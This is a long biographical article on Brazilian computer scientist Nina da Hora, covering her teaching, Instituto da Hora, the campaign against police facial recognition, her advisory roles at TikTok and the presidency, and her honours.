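# Nina da Hora: career and work of a Brazilian computer scientist and anti-racist hacker

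## Training at PUC-Rio and the idea of an anti-racist hacker

Nina da Hora (Ana Carolina Silva das Neves da Hora, born 1995) is a Brazilian computer scientist, teacher and activist who works on racism in automated systems. They earned a first degree in computer science at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) and a master's at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). They founded the research centre Instituto da Hora and call their work anti-racist hacking. Their career is notable mainly because it combines jobs that different people usually do. Da Hora has explained algorithms to teenagers, campaigned against police use of facial recognition, advised the Brazilian state and TikTok, and studied facial recognition models in a university laboratory.

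Algorithmic racism is racially unequal treatment that automated systems produce or reinforce, whether or not anyone intended it or wrote a racist rule. Silva (2023), in *Inov(ação)*, cites image software that identified Black people holding thermometers in photographs as criminals with guns, and software that reportedly always centred on the white faces in pictures that also included Black people. Silva attributes this to developers and to the users whose data and patterns feed the system's decisions.

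Digital rights are rights such as privacy, access and fair treatment, applied to data, networks and automated systems. Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces. It can verify a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or search for a person in a database, as when police check passers-by against a list of wanted people.

The term "algorithmic racism" was common in Brazil by the mid-2020s, though da Hora did not coin it. By 2024, journalists and academics had recorded harms from facial recognition in public spaces, the moderation of posts and advertisements on digital platforms, and the precarious conditions of platform workers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil* (2024), a report by IRIS, a Brazilian institute for research on the internet and society. Some uses of the term cover more than unequal treatment, and this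 wider sense matters for da Hora's later research. *Racismo algorítmico* (Felizardo, 2026), a Fast Company Brasil article in which da Hora explains the biases of AI, lists the erasure of cultures among the possible harms, along with the exclusion of people.

### The degree and the first teaching

The PUC-Rio degree is well documented, but its dates are not. Museu do Amanhã's *Ana Carolina da Hora*, an entry in the archive of a science museum in Rio de Janeiro, lists the degree without any years. Secondary accounts give 2015 for entry and 2023 for graduation. The graduation date conflicts with Stanford CCSRE's *Nina Da Hora*, a profile from the university's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity, which describes da Hora as a 25-year-old with a BS in computer science from PUC-Rio. Given a birth year of 1995, that age corresponds to 2020 or 2021. Either the profile counts a degree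 that da Hora was still finishing, or 2023 is wrong. Da Hora's description of themself there as a "scientist under construction" fits both explanations. The profile is consistent with entry in 2015, but the graduation year remains uncertain.

Da Hora began teaching early in the degree, whichever of these dates is right. In 2016 da Hora coordinated a group that taught programming to other women, about a year into the degree if the 2015 date is correct. The group was part of PyLadies, an international network of women who program in Python. Da Hora also earned a developer's certificate from the Apple Developer Academy, Apple's training programme for app developers. Museu do Amanhã and Stanford CCSRE both record the certificate, but neither gives a year.

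The record doesn't show a particular moment when da Hora, a programmer and teacher, turned to ethics. By the time of the Stanford profile, da Hora was already interested in fairness and ethics in AI, data privacy, the relations between algorithms and society, and science education. Da Hora's later statement in the *Global Directory* of A+ Alliance, a network that campaigns for fairer algorithms, also presents fairness, ethics, machine learning and activism as parts of one approach to changing how people develop AI tools. The statement is about purpose and includes little biography. A lesson from 2025, which survives in full, better shows how the teaching leads into the ethics, but it is easier to understand after an explanation of the anti-racist hacker idea.

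### What an anti-racist hacker does

Da Hora uses "anti-racist hacker" to mean someone who uses technical knowledge to expose and change racist uses of computing. "Hacker" here has its older meaning of a person who takes a system apart to learn how it works and then uses that knowledge for their own purposes, and it does not imply breaking into other people's computers.

Brazil had a tradition of politically engaged hacking before da Hora. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 6* (2026), an interviewee recalls the Culture Points programme of Gilberto Gil, the musician who became culture minister in 2003. The programme gave grassroots movements the means to set up studios running free software, which anyone may inspect and modify. Free-software enthusiasts taught young people from the hip-hop scene to record, edit and film with it, and studios opened in favelas. A hacker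 called Ikebanto joined the interviewee's political organisation, Grupo Kilombagem, and argued there that everyone should learn to program. The interviewee never quite learned but became convinced that it mattered. Nothing in the interview connects da Hora with this circle, but it shows that a Brazilian could already associate the word "hacker" with someone who teaches programming inside a political movement.

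The thermometer case helps distinguish da Hora's term from related ones. A security hacker would look for a way to break into the image-labelling system or make it fail on demand. That work need not involve racism, and software with no security holes could still label a thermometer in a Black person's hand as a gun. A diversity advocate would reasonably ask how many Black engineers the company employs, but a more mixed team could still train a model on the same pictures. An academic critic of technology would explain the history that made the error likely, and could do this well without reading any code. The anti-racist hacker needs enough technical skill to find where in the data or the model the "gun" label comes from, and then uses the finding to get the software changed or withdrawn.

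Da Hora's own career combines diversity work through PyLadies with election security assessments and academic papers. The term "anti-racist hacker" therefore describes someone who uses technical knowledge to challenge racism and bring about change, rather than a member of a separate profession.

Museu do Amanhã uses the idea more loosely, describing an anti-racist hacker "dedicated to creating decolonial technologies", meaning technologies that do not carry on the hierarchies left by colonial rule. The museum names no such technology, and the projects it credits to da Hora are a programming group, a YouTube channel and a podcast. For the early career, at least, the "expose" half of the definition is better documented, and da Hora did this mostly by teaching.

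### One channel, two names

Da Hora's YouTube channel is called Computação da Hora, according to the museum and the Stanford profile. The name includes her surname and is also Brazilian slang for something like "great computing". Instituto Serrapilheira, a private Brazilian foundation that supports science and science communication, instead calls her videos Computação sem Caô ("No Nonsense Computing").

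A renaming would explain the two names, but none of the three sources reports one. Their wording suggests a simpler explanation, that Computação sem Caô was a video series that appeared on the channel or came before it. Instituto Serrapilheira calls it a series of videos and uses the past tense, while the other two call the channel Computação da Hora. This inference rests on a few words, and other accounts use Computação sem Caô for the channel itself.

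The sources agree more about the videos' purpose. According to Instituto Serrapilheira, the series grew out of a challenge da Hora had taken on to explain algorithms to their grandmother, and it aimed to open computing to the general public and make the field more diverse in gender and race. The museum says the videos also taught "computational thinking", the habit of breaking a problem into steps that a machine could carry out. Da Hora later wrote *MyNews Explica! Algoritmos*, a book in Portuguese that aims to explain algorithms to a broad audience.

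### An algorithm as a cake

Chemin, Santos and Silva (2025) asked da Hora for a simple explanation of what an algorithm is in *Invisibilidade*, a podcast that secondary-school students made at Unicamp. Da Hora repeated the grandmother's lesson from the kitchen.

Da Hora explains algorithms by describing how to make a cake. The flour and eggs are variables, and each holds a piece of information that the cook will need. (In a program, a variable is a named place that stores a value, such as a user's age.) The next step is to break the eggs over the flour and beat until the mixture reaches a certain thickness. At this stage, the programmer looks at the problem with all the information in view and works out what should happen to it. Put together, the code gives a result. Da Hora concludes that the algorithm is the way you think out those instructions.

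The analogy is useful because it separates the data, the operations on the data and the output, which beginners tend to confuse. "Beat until it is this thick" corresponds to a loop with a stopping condition, in which the cook checks the thickness and keeps beating only while it falls short. Because da Hora locates the algorithm in the thinking rather than the typed code, two programmers could write the same algorithm in two languages, much as two cooks can follow the same recipe from different books. Instituto Serrapilheira reports a slightly different lesson from the cake analogy, that people use an algorithm to tell a machine what they want.

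The cake recipe is a misleading analogy for machine learning. A cook can read every line of a recipe, but in a system that learns, people choose the data and the goal, and training then sets a very large number of internal values that nobody wrote by hand. Much of what is called algorithmic racism arises in this process, so a listener who knew only the recipe analogy would probably look for a racist line in the instructions and not find it.

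Da Hora doesn't leave the students with only the cake. The conversation moves to TikTok, and the explanation changes shape. TikTok keeps its code private, and da Hora, who sits on an advisory council for the company, tells the students that the seat brings no secret information. What they know comes from research, including work by a colleague at the Federal University of Minas Gerais on how disinformation spreads on the platform. From this da Hora builds up the feed in layers:

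- **Recommendation.** If someone tells you about a horror novel, the system may later show you that novel, other horror, or more by the same author.
- **Personalisation.** To keep recommending, it has to learn what you like and consume, and the purpose is to hold you there.
- **Advertising.** The same knowledge steers you towards buying things.
- **Virality.** The feed also carries whatever people in your country are discussing that week, whether or not it matches your tastes.

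Da Hora adds that the company changes the mix monthly and sometimes weekly, so any description is provisional. Da Hora is less convincing on advertising, saying that "they" somehow heard what you said. This suggests that phones listen in, but records of what people search for, watch and buy would produce the same uncanny advertisements without a microphone.

Da Hora then turns to racism. She says that people studying how to fight racism on TikTok met so many hateful comments that they stayed to argue with the accounts behind them and got stuck in a loop. Their replies counted as engagement. If a racist video draws a hundred approving comments and a hundred furious ones, a ranking system based on the number of comments counts all two hundred and shows the video to more people. Prejudiced posts collect likes, comments and reposts, and da Hora concludes that the algorithm has to absorb them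 because they make the company money.

Chemin and colleagues offer no measurements, and "has to" is too strong, since advertisers who dislike appearing beside racist videos give a platform a reason to push the other way. But the mechanism is sound as far as it goes, and it closely fits the definition of algorithmic racism. Once somebody has chosen to maximise engagement, the feed can spread racist videos without anyone at TikTok favouring them. The example also shows, about as clearly as anything available, how da Hora gets from teaching to ethics, because once a class understands that an algorithm is a set of instructions towards a goal, some student will want to know who chose the goal.

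One of the presenters, Veronica, had already closed her TikTok account because it kept showing her discriminatory videos. She concluded from da Hora's explanation that even her hostile comments might have helped spread those videos.

### Ogunhê and the columns

The podcast Ogunhê deals with a different exclusion, that of Black people from the history of science. Its name is the greeting to Ogum, the deity of iron and tools in Afro-Brazilian religion. In *Ogunhe Podcast*, presented at an online congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, da Hora described the goal as recovering the history of Black scientists and making their work visible, so that Black listeners feel represented and everyone can see what those scientists contributed to society. The podcast also includes interviews, which da Hora uses to build links between Africa and Brazil in the hard sciences. Da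 Hora told the congress that people in 22 countries had listened on Spotify, though this figure doesn't show how many people listened.

A podcast about dead mathematicians fits with her anti-racist hacking if the harm she is trying to address includes the belief that Black people use technology but don't invent it. Correcting software would not change that belief.

Da Hora has also written columns for MIT Technology Review Brasil and Gizmodo, and in 2022 she spoke at the Wired Festival Brasil on Afrofuturism, a current in art and thought that imagines Black futures through science and technology. Other educators have taken up the approach. An essay on Blogueiras Negras, a site for Black women's writing, describes workshops where girls from poor outlying districts learn to program by telling their own stories. It lists da Hora and the American scholar Safiya Umoja Noble among the researchers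 who have explored algorithmic racism. According to the essay, pupils taught this way can identify, denounce and subvert such racism.

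## Instituto da Hora and the campaign against facial recognition

In 2020 da Hora founded Instituto da Hora, which gave their teaching an institutional base and, later, outside funding. *Propostas selecionadas* (2024), Fundação Banco do Brasil's list of projects it chose to support, describes the institute as a non-profit in Duque de Caxias, a city next to Rio de Janeiro. Its stated aims are to spread scientific knowledge, strengthen anti-racist views of technology and advance digital rights, through research, networking and advocacy. Da Hora directs it and, in their statement for A+ Alliance, describes its work as promoting digital rights alongside Black and Indigenous communities. According to *TIC, governança da internet, gênero, raça e diversidade* (Barbosa, Kremer and colleagues, 2026), one member is Ray Baniwa, a communicator and researcher of the Baniwa people, from the Rio Negro region.

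The larger of the institute's two published grants came from the Ford Foundation in the United States. The foundation's grant record, *For research, training and anti-racist engagement on the race and technology agenda*, lists $150,000 approved in September 2023 and another $65,000 in January 2024, for work running to August 2025. It translates the institute's name literally, as "Institute of the Hour". Fundação Banco do Brasil approved R$250,000 for an information security course for young people from poor outlying districts in the north and northeast. The course also aims to get them into technology jobs.

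An earlier course, EncriptaDes, had a similar audience. The institute ran it for young people in Belém and Recife with two local partners, Manas Digitais and Pajubá Tech, and support from the Baobá Fund. The institute encouraged Black, Indigenous and LGBT people to take part, as well as quilombolas (members of communities descended from people who escaped slavery). The funders' records don't mention HoraLab, another of the institute's programmes, so the courses are the part of its teaching that outsiders can assess best.

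### What the students reported

In *Tecnologia é sobre pessoas*, Xavier (2025) studied EncriptaDes and an introductory course at PretaLab, a Rio initiative that trains Black and Indigenous women in technology. The paper is based on Xavier's master's dissertation and uses semi-structured interviews with participants, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. Xavier analyzed the interviews using thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels relevant passages, groups the labels into themes and checks the themes against the interviews.

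Participants said education had changed their lives, and the Black women among them said they had joined a community where they felt welcome, understood and stronger. Xavier calls this "modern *aquilombamento*", after the quilombos. Participants also described racism and sexism in daily life and in technology, where some people denied that racism existed at all.

Xavier doesn't report how many people she interviewed, so readers can't tell whether a theme came from three participants or thirty. The study also has no comparison group and no measurements from before the courses. People who sign up for a security course may already be heading into technology careers, and those who enjoyed it are probably more willing to be interviewed. The study is decent evidence that some students valued the company of others like themselves, but it can't show that EncriptaDes raised anyone's skills or income.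 It also can't show whether EncriptaDes worked better than PretaLab's course, because Xavier presents the results of the two together.

### Digital sovereignty and privacy

The institute is also interested in the data that communities produce. Digital sovereignty is a community's control over the data and technical systems it depends on. Brazilian social movements took the underlying idea from older struggles over land and food. SOF (2022), a Brazilian feminist organisation, reports that these movements call a community sovereign when it democratically controls, without outside interference, the systems that secure what it considers essential.

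Privacy usually belongs to one person at a time, so respecting it can leave a community's shared knowledge unprotected. At a seminar that Fundação Heinrich Böll (2026) recorded, Baniwa warned of a new "digital extractivism", in which ancestral knowledge stored on large companies' platforms feeds AI systems without the consent of the peoples it comes from. If an elder records a traditional story and agrees to put the video online, nobody has violated the elder's privacy. But the story belongs to a whole people, who never agreed to let a company train a model on it, and a law that requires only the speaker's consent would not protect them. Baniwa was speaking for Rede Wayuri, an Indigenous communication network, so this is a member's concern and not necessarily the institute's official definition. Rede Wayuri itself publishes digitally, so the warning is not a call to give up technology.

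Individual consent also offers little protection against a police camera in a public square, because passers-by can't refuse to have their faces scanned except by staying away. People have to decide together whether the camera should be there.

### Get My Face Out of Your Sight

Digital rights activists launched the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira in May 2022, according to Bellini and Carniel in *Tecnologias de controle e a produção da humanidade*. The name means "Get My Face Out of Your Sight", and *mira* also means a gun sight. In a booklet published that December, the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) described the campaign's demand as a total ban on digital facial recognition in public security, which would not affect its use in phones and banking apps. The campaign rejects a moratorium as insufficient because it regards constant, indiscriminate surveillance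 as a violation of rights even if the software makes no mistakes.

The campaign has lobbied police and lawmakers, written open letters and produced educational material. EPIC (2024), a US privacy organisation, gave it an international award for this work. Brasil de Fato (2023) reported that 50 organisations had signed a letter against facial recognition by December 2023. The campaign's reach offline is less certain. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, an academic study of three Brazilian campaigns for a ban, found that they concentrated on digital mobilisation and that partnerships with neighbourhood groups remained both a challenge and an opportunity.

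Secondary accounts list da Hora as a member of the campaign, but it is unclear whether they helped lead it. Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* names the lawyer Horrara Moreira as its coordinator. Da Hora's contribution to a related report is easier to trace. They worked with Conectas, a Brazilian human rights organisation, on *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), published by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. One of the report's principles would require police to assess the technology's effect on fundamental rights, and whether it is strictly necessary and proportionate, before any new use.

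Those are conditions for using facial recognition, while the campaign opposes any police use of it. The positions are compatible if the conditions are a fallback for places where police already have the software. Even then, a police force that passed every assessment could cite the principles to defend a use the campaign opposes. In her later research, da Hora moves further towards rejecting the technology.

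In *Surveillance Algorithms*, a feature from late 2025, da Hora argues that Brazil's limited regulation of facial recognition, its long history of racial inequality and the lack of openness in how police use the systems each make software errors more dangerous. Da Hora adds that authorities have already used the technology to monitor football supporters, protests and street Carnival, which may discourage people from demonstrating. Conectas' *Lack of regulation and inequality exacerbate flaws in facial recognition in Brazil* (2025) attributes the same view to da Hora.

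The 2025 interview is a safer guide to da Hora's views than an earlier argument attributed to her. Bellini and Carniel credit "Belli and da Hora (2023)" with the argument that AI in Brazilian security policy lacks oversight and deepens racial inequality instead of reducing violence. But the entry in their bibliography is a Folha de S.Paulo article of 20 January 2023 about what is exciting and frightening in ChatGPT. The article could mention policing in passing, but it is an odd source for this argument, and the citation may be a mistake. Luca Belli, a law professor who studies digital regulation, did write about facial recognition at length in *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, a chapter he co-wrote with Gaspar and Zingales, not da Hora.

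### The 90.5 per cent figure

The best-known figure in this debate comes from the Network of Security Observatories, a group of Brazilian research centres, which found that 90.5% of the people police arrested through facial recognition between March and October 2019 were Black. Later accounts have altered it slightly. Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* gives 90% and limits it to people accused of non-violent crimes, while *Surveillance Algorithms* puts "more than 90%" in the present tense, as if it described arrests today.

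Neither account gives the number of arrests. A figure of 90.5% requires at least 21 people (19 of 21, rounded), but the total could be much higher. Without that total and the number of people whose race the researchers could establish, a reader can't judge how much a few more cases would have changed the percentage.

Even an exact count of arrests by race would not show the cause of any disparity. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, a project that monitors police technology, explains in *Surveillance Algorithms* that the Brazilian systems compare passers-by with a national database of people who have outstanding arrest warrants. If nine in ten people on that list were Black, everyone on it was equally likely to pass a camera, the software never erred, and police acted on every alert, about nine in ten arrests would be of Black people. A racially balanced list could produce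 the same percentage if cameras were placed mainly in Black neighbourhoods, the software mismatched Black faces more often, or officers followed up alerts on Black suspects more readily.

The figure shows who bears the consequences of the system, which may be enough to meet the definition of algorithmic racism, since that definition doesn't require faulty software. The figure is a poor argument for buying a more accurate product, because greater accuracy wouldn't change the list, the cameras or the officers.

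### Mistaken arrests

Individual errors give more direct evidence of how the systems fail. Bellini and Carniel cite O Panóptico's finding that seven of 11 arrests in a 2019 operation at Rio's Maracanã stadium were mistaken. They also describe a woman whom police detained in Copacabana in July 2019 after software wrongly matched her to a murder suspect. Police were still looking for the suspect even though they had arrested the real culprit in 2015. In another case, police in Brasília matched a robber's image to the registry photograph of a bricklayer who lived more than 2,000 km away. He spent three days in detention for a crime committed while he was building a neighbour's wall.

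The same article reports 73 mistaken identifications between 2012 and 2020, 58 of them of Black men. Facial recognition software probably didn't cause them all, since police began using it on a large scale only around 2019. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's booklet distinguishes the software from *photographic* recognition, in which a witness or victim picks a suspect out of police photographs. That older practice also causes wrongful arrests, and a ban on the software wouldn't end it.

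More recent counts show rapid growth. Brasil de Fato reported about 200 public security projects in December 2023. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by O Panóptico's parent research centre (CESeC) and Brazil's federal public defenders (DPU), found 337 active projects with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. By September 2025, the centre's coordinator, Nunes, was citing 442 projects and 87 million people in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*. Some of the increase may come from better counting, and some people included in the population figures may rarely pass a camera.

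Errors are much harder to count. Rodrigues (2025), in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, reports 24 documented failures from 2019 to April 2025. This is almost certainly too low, since a mistaken stop is recorded only if somebody makes it public. In one such public case, police approached a Black woman three times at a festival in Aracaju, in the northeast, and took her away in such distress that she wet herself, according to INCLO, which dates the incident to 2024. *Surveillance Algorithms* dates what appears to be the same case to November 2023.

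Even good software would make errors when scanning large crowds. A system might scan a million faces, 100 of them belonging to wanted people. If it finds 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will raise about 1,090 alerts, of which roughly 1,000 are false. Police can require a higher threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match, but the system will then miss more wanted people.

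### The argument over public safety

Supporters of the technology say it protects the public, prevents crime and helps police identify and find wanted people (Freitas, Sousa and Nora, 2025, *A aplicação da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial na segurança pública brasileira*). Officials in Rio defended it as effective against crime when the military police gained access to more than 1,000 cameras in stations and along transport routes. Bahia's state government also considers its programme a success, and Bahia had made the most arrests of the few states that supplied data to researchers.

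The campaign answers that nobody has proved that facial recognition improves safety. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa* (2022) makes this objection to São Paulo's camera network, which was to connect 20,000 new cameras by 2024 at an estimated R$70 million a year. *Surveillance Algorithms* puts Bahia's costs at $126.35 million up to July 2026, for 78 of the state's 417 municipalities, and reports that over half of the arrests concerned minor crimes. Lima says that crime in the state has not improved and that police have killed more people.

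Neither side's evidence settles whether the cameras work. Arrest counts don't measure whether crime fell, and police might have found the same people without the cameras. Violence in Bahia rose, but it might have risen faster without them. A proper test would compare similar districts with and without the software, and would need operating data that researchers say police seldom publish.

The supporters' best argument still holds, because catching someone wanted for murder has some value even if the overall crime rate doesn't change. A campaign that objected only to errors would have to weigh that benefit against the number of wrongful arrests. Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira doesn't have to, because it objects to mass surveillance itself, but it has the harder task of persuading people who would accept surveillance for safety.

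### The law

Brazilian public bodies have used facial recognition since at least 2011 without a general law on it, according to Belli and colleagues. The 2018 data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive but exempts processing for public security and criminal investigation. *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance* (Ramiro and Cruz, 2023) also discusses this exemption. The law leaves such processing to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed by late 2025. The national data protection authority therefore has no direct power over police projects, and states and cities can set their own terms for adopting systems.

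Orders from the Ministry of Justice fill part of the gap. According to CESeC/DPU, order 793 of 2019 consolidated police use, and *Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* examines an order from 2025. Because a ministry can replace such orders without a vote in Congress, they are a weaker safeguard than a statute. The National Human Rights Council (CNDH) has leaned toward restricting the technology. The recitals of its *Resolução 17* cite a European Parliament report that called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces.

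In Congress, one bill would set transparency and audit rules and another would impose a temporary moratorium, but neither had passed by late 2025. The main contest was over Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI. By mid-December, its rapporteur, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had proposed looser rules for facial recognition in public spaces. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) records that the campaign and Coalizão Direitos na Rede jointly opposed the change, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The campaign had demanded a ban in 2022, but by the end of 2025 it was trying to stop the rules from becoming weaker. Congress may have changed the situation during 2026.

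## Advisory posts, present positions and honours

Besides campaigning against facial recognition from outside, Da Hora has worked inside institutions, advising the Brazilian government and TikTok and joining a body that examined the 2022 election. These posts carry very different powers. If the problem were racist videos on TikTok, for example, a decision-maker could change how the feed ranks them, and an inspector could demand to see the ranking system and report what it does. An adviser can only recommend a change, which the company can ignore.

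Da Hora makes decisions as director of Instituto da Hora, but none of the outside posts lets da Hora order a company or public body to change a system. The election post involved inspection, and the seats at TikTok, on the president's council and at Chatham House are advisory.

### The electoral court's transparency commission

According to Museu do Amanhã, da Hora assessed the security and transparency of the 2022 election as a member of the Superior Electoral Court's Transparency Commission, and helped make the subject easier for the people involved to follow. The court runs Brazil's national elections, and the commission included outside experts. Brazilians vote on electronic machines, so voters can't watch anyone count the ballots. Before the election, President Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly alleged without evidence that the machines were open to fraud.

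An adviser might tell the court to test more machines, while an inspector can watch the test and ask why a machine failed. The court still made the final decisions, and the museum doesn't identify any flaw that da Hora found or any procedure that the court changed as a result. Secondary accounts agree that da Hora served for the 2022 election, but the museum's biography is undated, so this report treats the post as unconfirmed.

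### TikTok's safety council in Brazil

Da Hora had "recently" joined TikTok's council when Stanford CCSRE profiled them at age 25, so the appointment dates from about 2020 or 2021. They still held the seat when they spoke to the student podcasters at Unicamp in 2025.

Council members meet TikTok's regional leaders every three months to discuss online safety, child safety, digital literacy, mental health and human rights, according to a company announcement carried by the Brazilian developers' site BrazilJS, *TikTok apresenta Conselho Consultivo de Segurança do Brasil*. They also prepare a report with formal recommendations. Stanford CCSRE says da Hora contributes to discussions of content policies, safety strategies and product launches.

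The announcement names five members at the top but profiles six. They include Mariana Valente, a director of the research centre InternetLab, and Thiago Amparo, a law professor who teaches human rights and discrimination law. Fabricio Benvenuto, a disinformation specialist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, is probably the colleague whose research da Hora cited to the students. Because these are serious researchers, the council is harder to dismiss as just for show, and their names are more useful to TikTok.

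### The president's council

Congresso em Foco, a political news site, lists da Hora among the 246 members of the Council for Sustainable Economic and Social Development (CDESS) at its first meeting after being revived, on 4 May 2023. The council, usually called the Conselhão or "big council", advises the president on development policy. It dates from 2003, but the government abolished it in 2019 and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived it by decree in March 2023. *Conselhão*, the council's report on its work from 2023 to mid-2026, also lists da Hora as a member. The council had 287 members by mid-2026.

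At the first meeting, according to the news site Cleber Toledo, Lula told members that they were there not to praise the government but to help govern and to say how they wanted things done. That description is generous, because the body can only advise and is very large. If a three-hour plenary gave all 287 members equal time, each would speak for less than 40 seconds. The members range from the retail executive Luiza Trajano to the Indigenous leader Davi Kopenawa Yanomami.

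The council does most of its detailed work in smaller groups, including five standing committees. The technology committee has discussed AI, digital inclusion and a national digital plan, and has issued recommendations on AI. The rights and democracy committee has worked on public security and the regulation of digital platforms. Either would suit da Hora, but the member list gives only names and doesn't show which recommendations da Hora helped to write. In their statement for A+ Alliance, da Hora describes the role as volunteer adviser to the presidency on technology, AI and science.

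Members of social movements have disagreed about how much such a council can do. Ayala Ferreira, a council member and a national coordinator of the landless workers' movement MST, told Brasil de Fato that the council's return was a unique moment for national development. Miguel Stédile argued in the same outlet that the government also needed to develop other forms of participation.

### Research and international posts

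The *Digital Society Programme* at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, brings together people from technology and policy for candid discussion and researches subjects such as the governance of AI. In a statement for A+ Alliance written after March 2024, da Hora mentions contributing to the institute's "global council on responsible AI". This is probably the Responsible AI Taskforce that Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024) thank for its help in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*. Two contributors to that essay collection belonged to the taskforce, but da Hora did not write any of the essays.

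The best dated evidence for da Hora's Chatham House seat is a November 2025 author biography accompanying an article by Marini, da Hora and Avila (2025), in *Recognition under suspicion*. It lists da Hora on technology councils at Chatham House and the Brazilian presidency. Authors usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a membership list from Chatham House would be.

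Technology companies fund policy institutes too. Google Search paid for the essay collection, and two Google employees wrote one of its chapters. This doesn't show that Google controlled the contents, which include a proposal for a publicly owned British AI company modelled on the BBC and Gwagwa's argument that AI must embed the values of historically oppressed peoples. A critic who turned down every institution with such funding would have few left to advise.

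Two other posts are unconfirmed. Museu do Amanhã lists da Hora as a researcher at the Center for Technology and Society of Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank. The centre studies how digital technology affects law, rights and public policy. Secondary accounts also describe da Hora as a former consultant to the UN Development Programme, which helps countries reduce poverty and inequality, but they give neither the dates nor the subject of the consultancy.

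### Advising a company while criticising it

In a statement for A+ Alliance, da Hora promises to help reduce the harm done by "major tech conglomerates in Silicon Valley". In the next sentence, they list their seat on TikTok's council. TikTok's parent company is Chinese, so there is no literal contradiction, but da Hora's criticism of feeds that profit from racist posts applies to TikTok as much as to any Californian company. Da Hora doesn't explain in the statement how the council seat is consistent with the promise.

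Da Hora told the students that the seat brings no secret information, which weakens one common argument for taking such a seat, that insiders learn things outside critics can't. A better argument is that advisers can object early. If TikTok planned a beauty filter that lightens dark skin, for example, an adviser could explain the problem before the launch, when dropping the filter would be easier than withdrawing it after millions of people had started using it. Also, if a critic refuses the seat, the company could give it to someone who cares less about racism.

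The case against is that TikTok benefits from the council whether or not it takes the advice. In the announcement, Jeff Collins, a senior director of trust and safety at the company, said the council was part of a strategy to understand local cultures, keep the platform safe and build trust. Well-known members may build trust as soon as the company announces them, even if managers never act on their advice and it therefore does nothing to make the platform safer.

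TikTok has since cited dialogue with its Brazilian safety council as an example of consulting experts, in slides that the electoral court's training school hosts online. In the same slides, the company says it keeps unverified claims about the results of ongoing elections out of its recommended feed. The slides were presumably meant for people concerned with elections, and da Hora is said to have joined the same court's commission. TikTok doesn't say in the slides what the council advised or whether the company followed the advice.

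TikTok's record on child safety shows that a seat on its advisory council may achieve little. Child safety was one of the council's subjects from the start, yet Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, found that TikTok did not check the age of people who browsed without an account. Children under 13, whom the company's own rules exclude, could therefore use the app without restrictions. TikTok collected their data to choose videos and show them advertisements. Instituto Alana also accuses the company of encouraging children to use the app, citing a safety campaign that it says TikTok designed for children and promoted on television.

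This doesn't prove the council gave bad advice. Its members may have raised the problem and been overruled, or TikTok may never have told them how unregistered browsing worked. The announcement promised formal recommendations but not their publication, so outsiders can't tell.

On the evidence so far, the worry about legitimacy is stronger than the case for access. TikTok has cited the council to reassure others, but neither TikTok in its announcement nor da Hora in their statements named anything the company changed because of it. Membership doesn't seem to have silenced da Hora, who said on a podcast made by teenagers, while on the council, that racist posts make TikTok money. If TikTok published each of the council's recommendations with the company's reply, people could judge whether the access was worth having.

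The president's council carries a similar risk. CDESS claims that participation makes policies more legitimate and reduces dissent, so a government could cite the council's members to defend a policy that some of them opposed. But CDESS publishes its committees' reports, so readers can compare the recommendations with what the government later did. Voters can also remove a president, whereas people who dislike TikTok's decisions can do little except leave the app.

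### Present positions

CDESS is the only outside body whose own records confirm da Hora's membership in 2026. The evidence for the other posts is older or comes from da Hora.

| Position | Power | Latest source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder and director, Instituto da Hora | Decides | November 2025, Marini and colleagues (as founder) | Confirmed |
| Member, CDESS | Advises | Mid-2026, CDESS | Confirmed by the council |
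| Member, Chatham House's council on responsible AI | Advises | November 2025, Marini and colleagues | Author biography only |
| Member, TikTok's safety council in Brazil | Advises | 2025, Chemin and colleagues | Da Hora's own account; TikTok announced the original appointment |
| Researcher, Center for Technology and Society, Fundação Getulio Vargas | Researches | Undated, Museu do Amanhã | Unconfirmed |

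The research post at Fundação Getulio Vargas may have ended. Da Hora left it out of both the A+ Alliance statement and the 2025 author biography, which mention the institute, the study at Unicamp and the advisory seats. In the A+ Alliance statement, da Hora also mentions working on art, AI and racism with the Museu da Língua Portuguesa (Museum of the Portuguese Language) and the São Paulo Biennial, but doesn't claim a permanent post at either.

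### Honours

Da Hora's best documented honour is the Ford Global Fellowship, which the Ford Foundation (2024) announced on 28 March 2024. The programme supports emerging leaders who work against inequality, and da Hora was one of 26 new fellows, three of them Brazilian. Each received individual coaching and $25,000 without conditions. The Ford Foundation lists da Hora as "Computer Scientist and Hacker".

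The Ford Foundation did not say why it chose each fellow. In its *Meet the 2024 class of Ford Global Fellows!*, da Hora names algorithmic justice and algorithmic racism as the challenge they are working on. The foundation was already funding Instituto da Hora, so the fellowship shows an existing funder's continued confidence more than a new outside judgement.

In March 2022 da Hora won the technology category of the Nise da Silveira award, given by Rio de Janeiro's secretariat for women's policies. According to Museu do Amanhã, a popular vote decided the winner, so the prize is better evidence of da Hora's public following than of the quality of their research. This account relies mainly on the museum's biography of da Hora, without a statement from the secretariat to confirm it.

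The museum also says da Hora was named to Forbes Brasil's 2021 Under 30 list of notable young people, which the magazine published on 31 December that year. The museum doesn't quote the magazine's reason for the choice.

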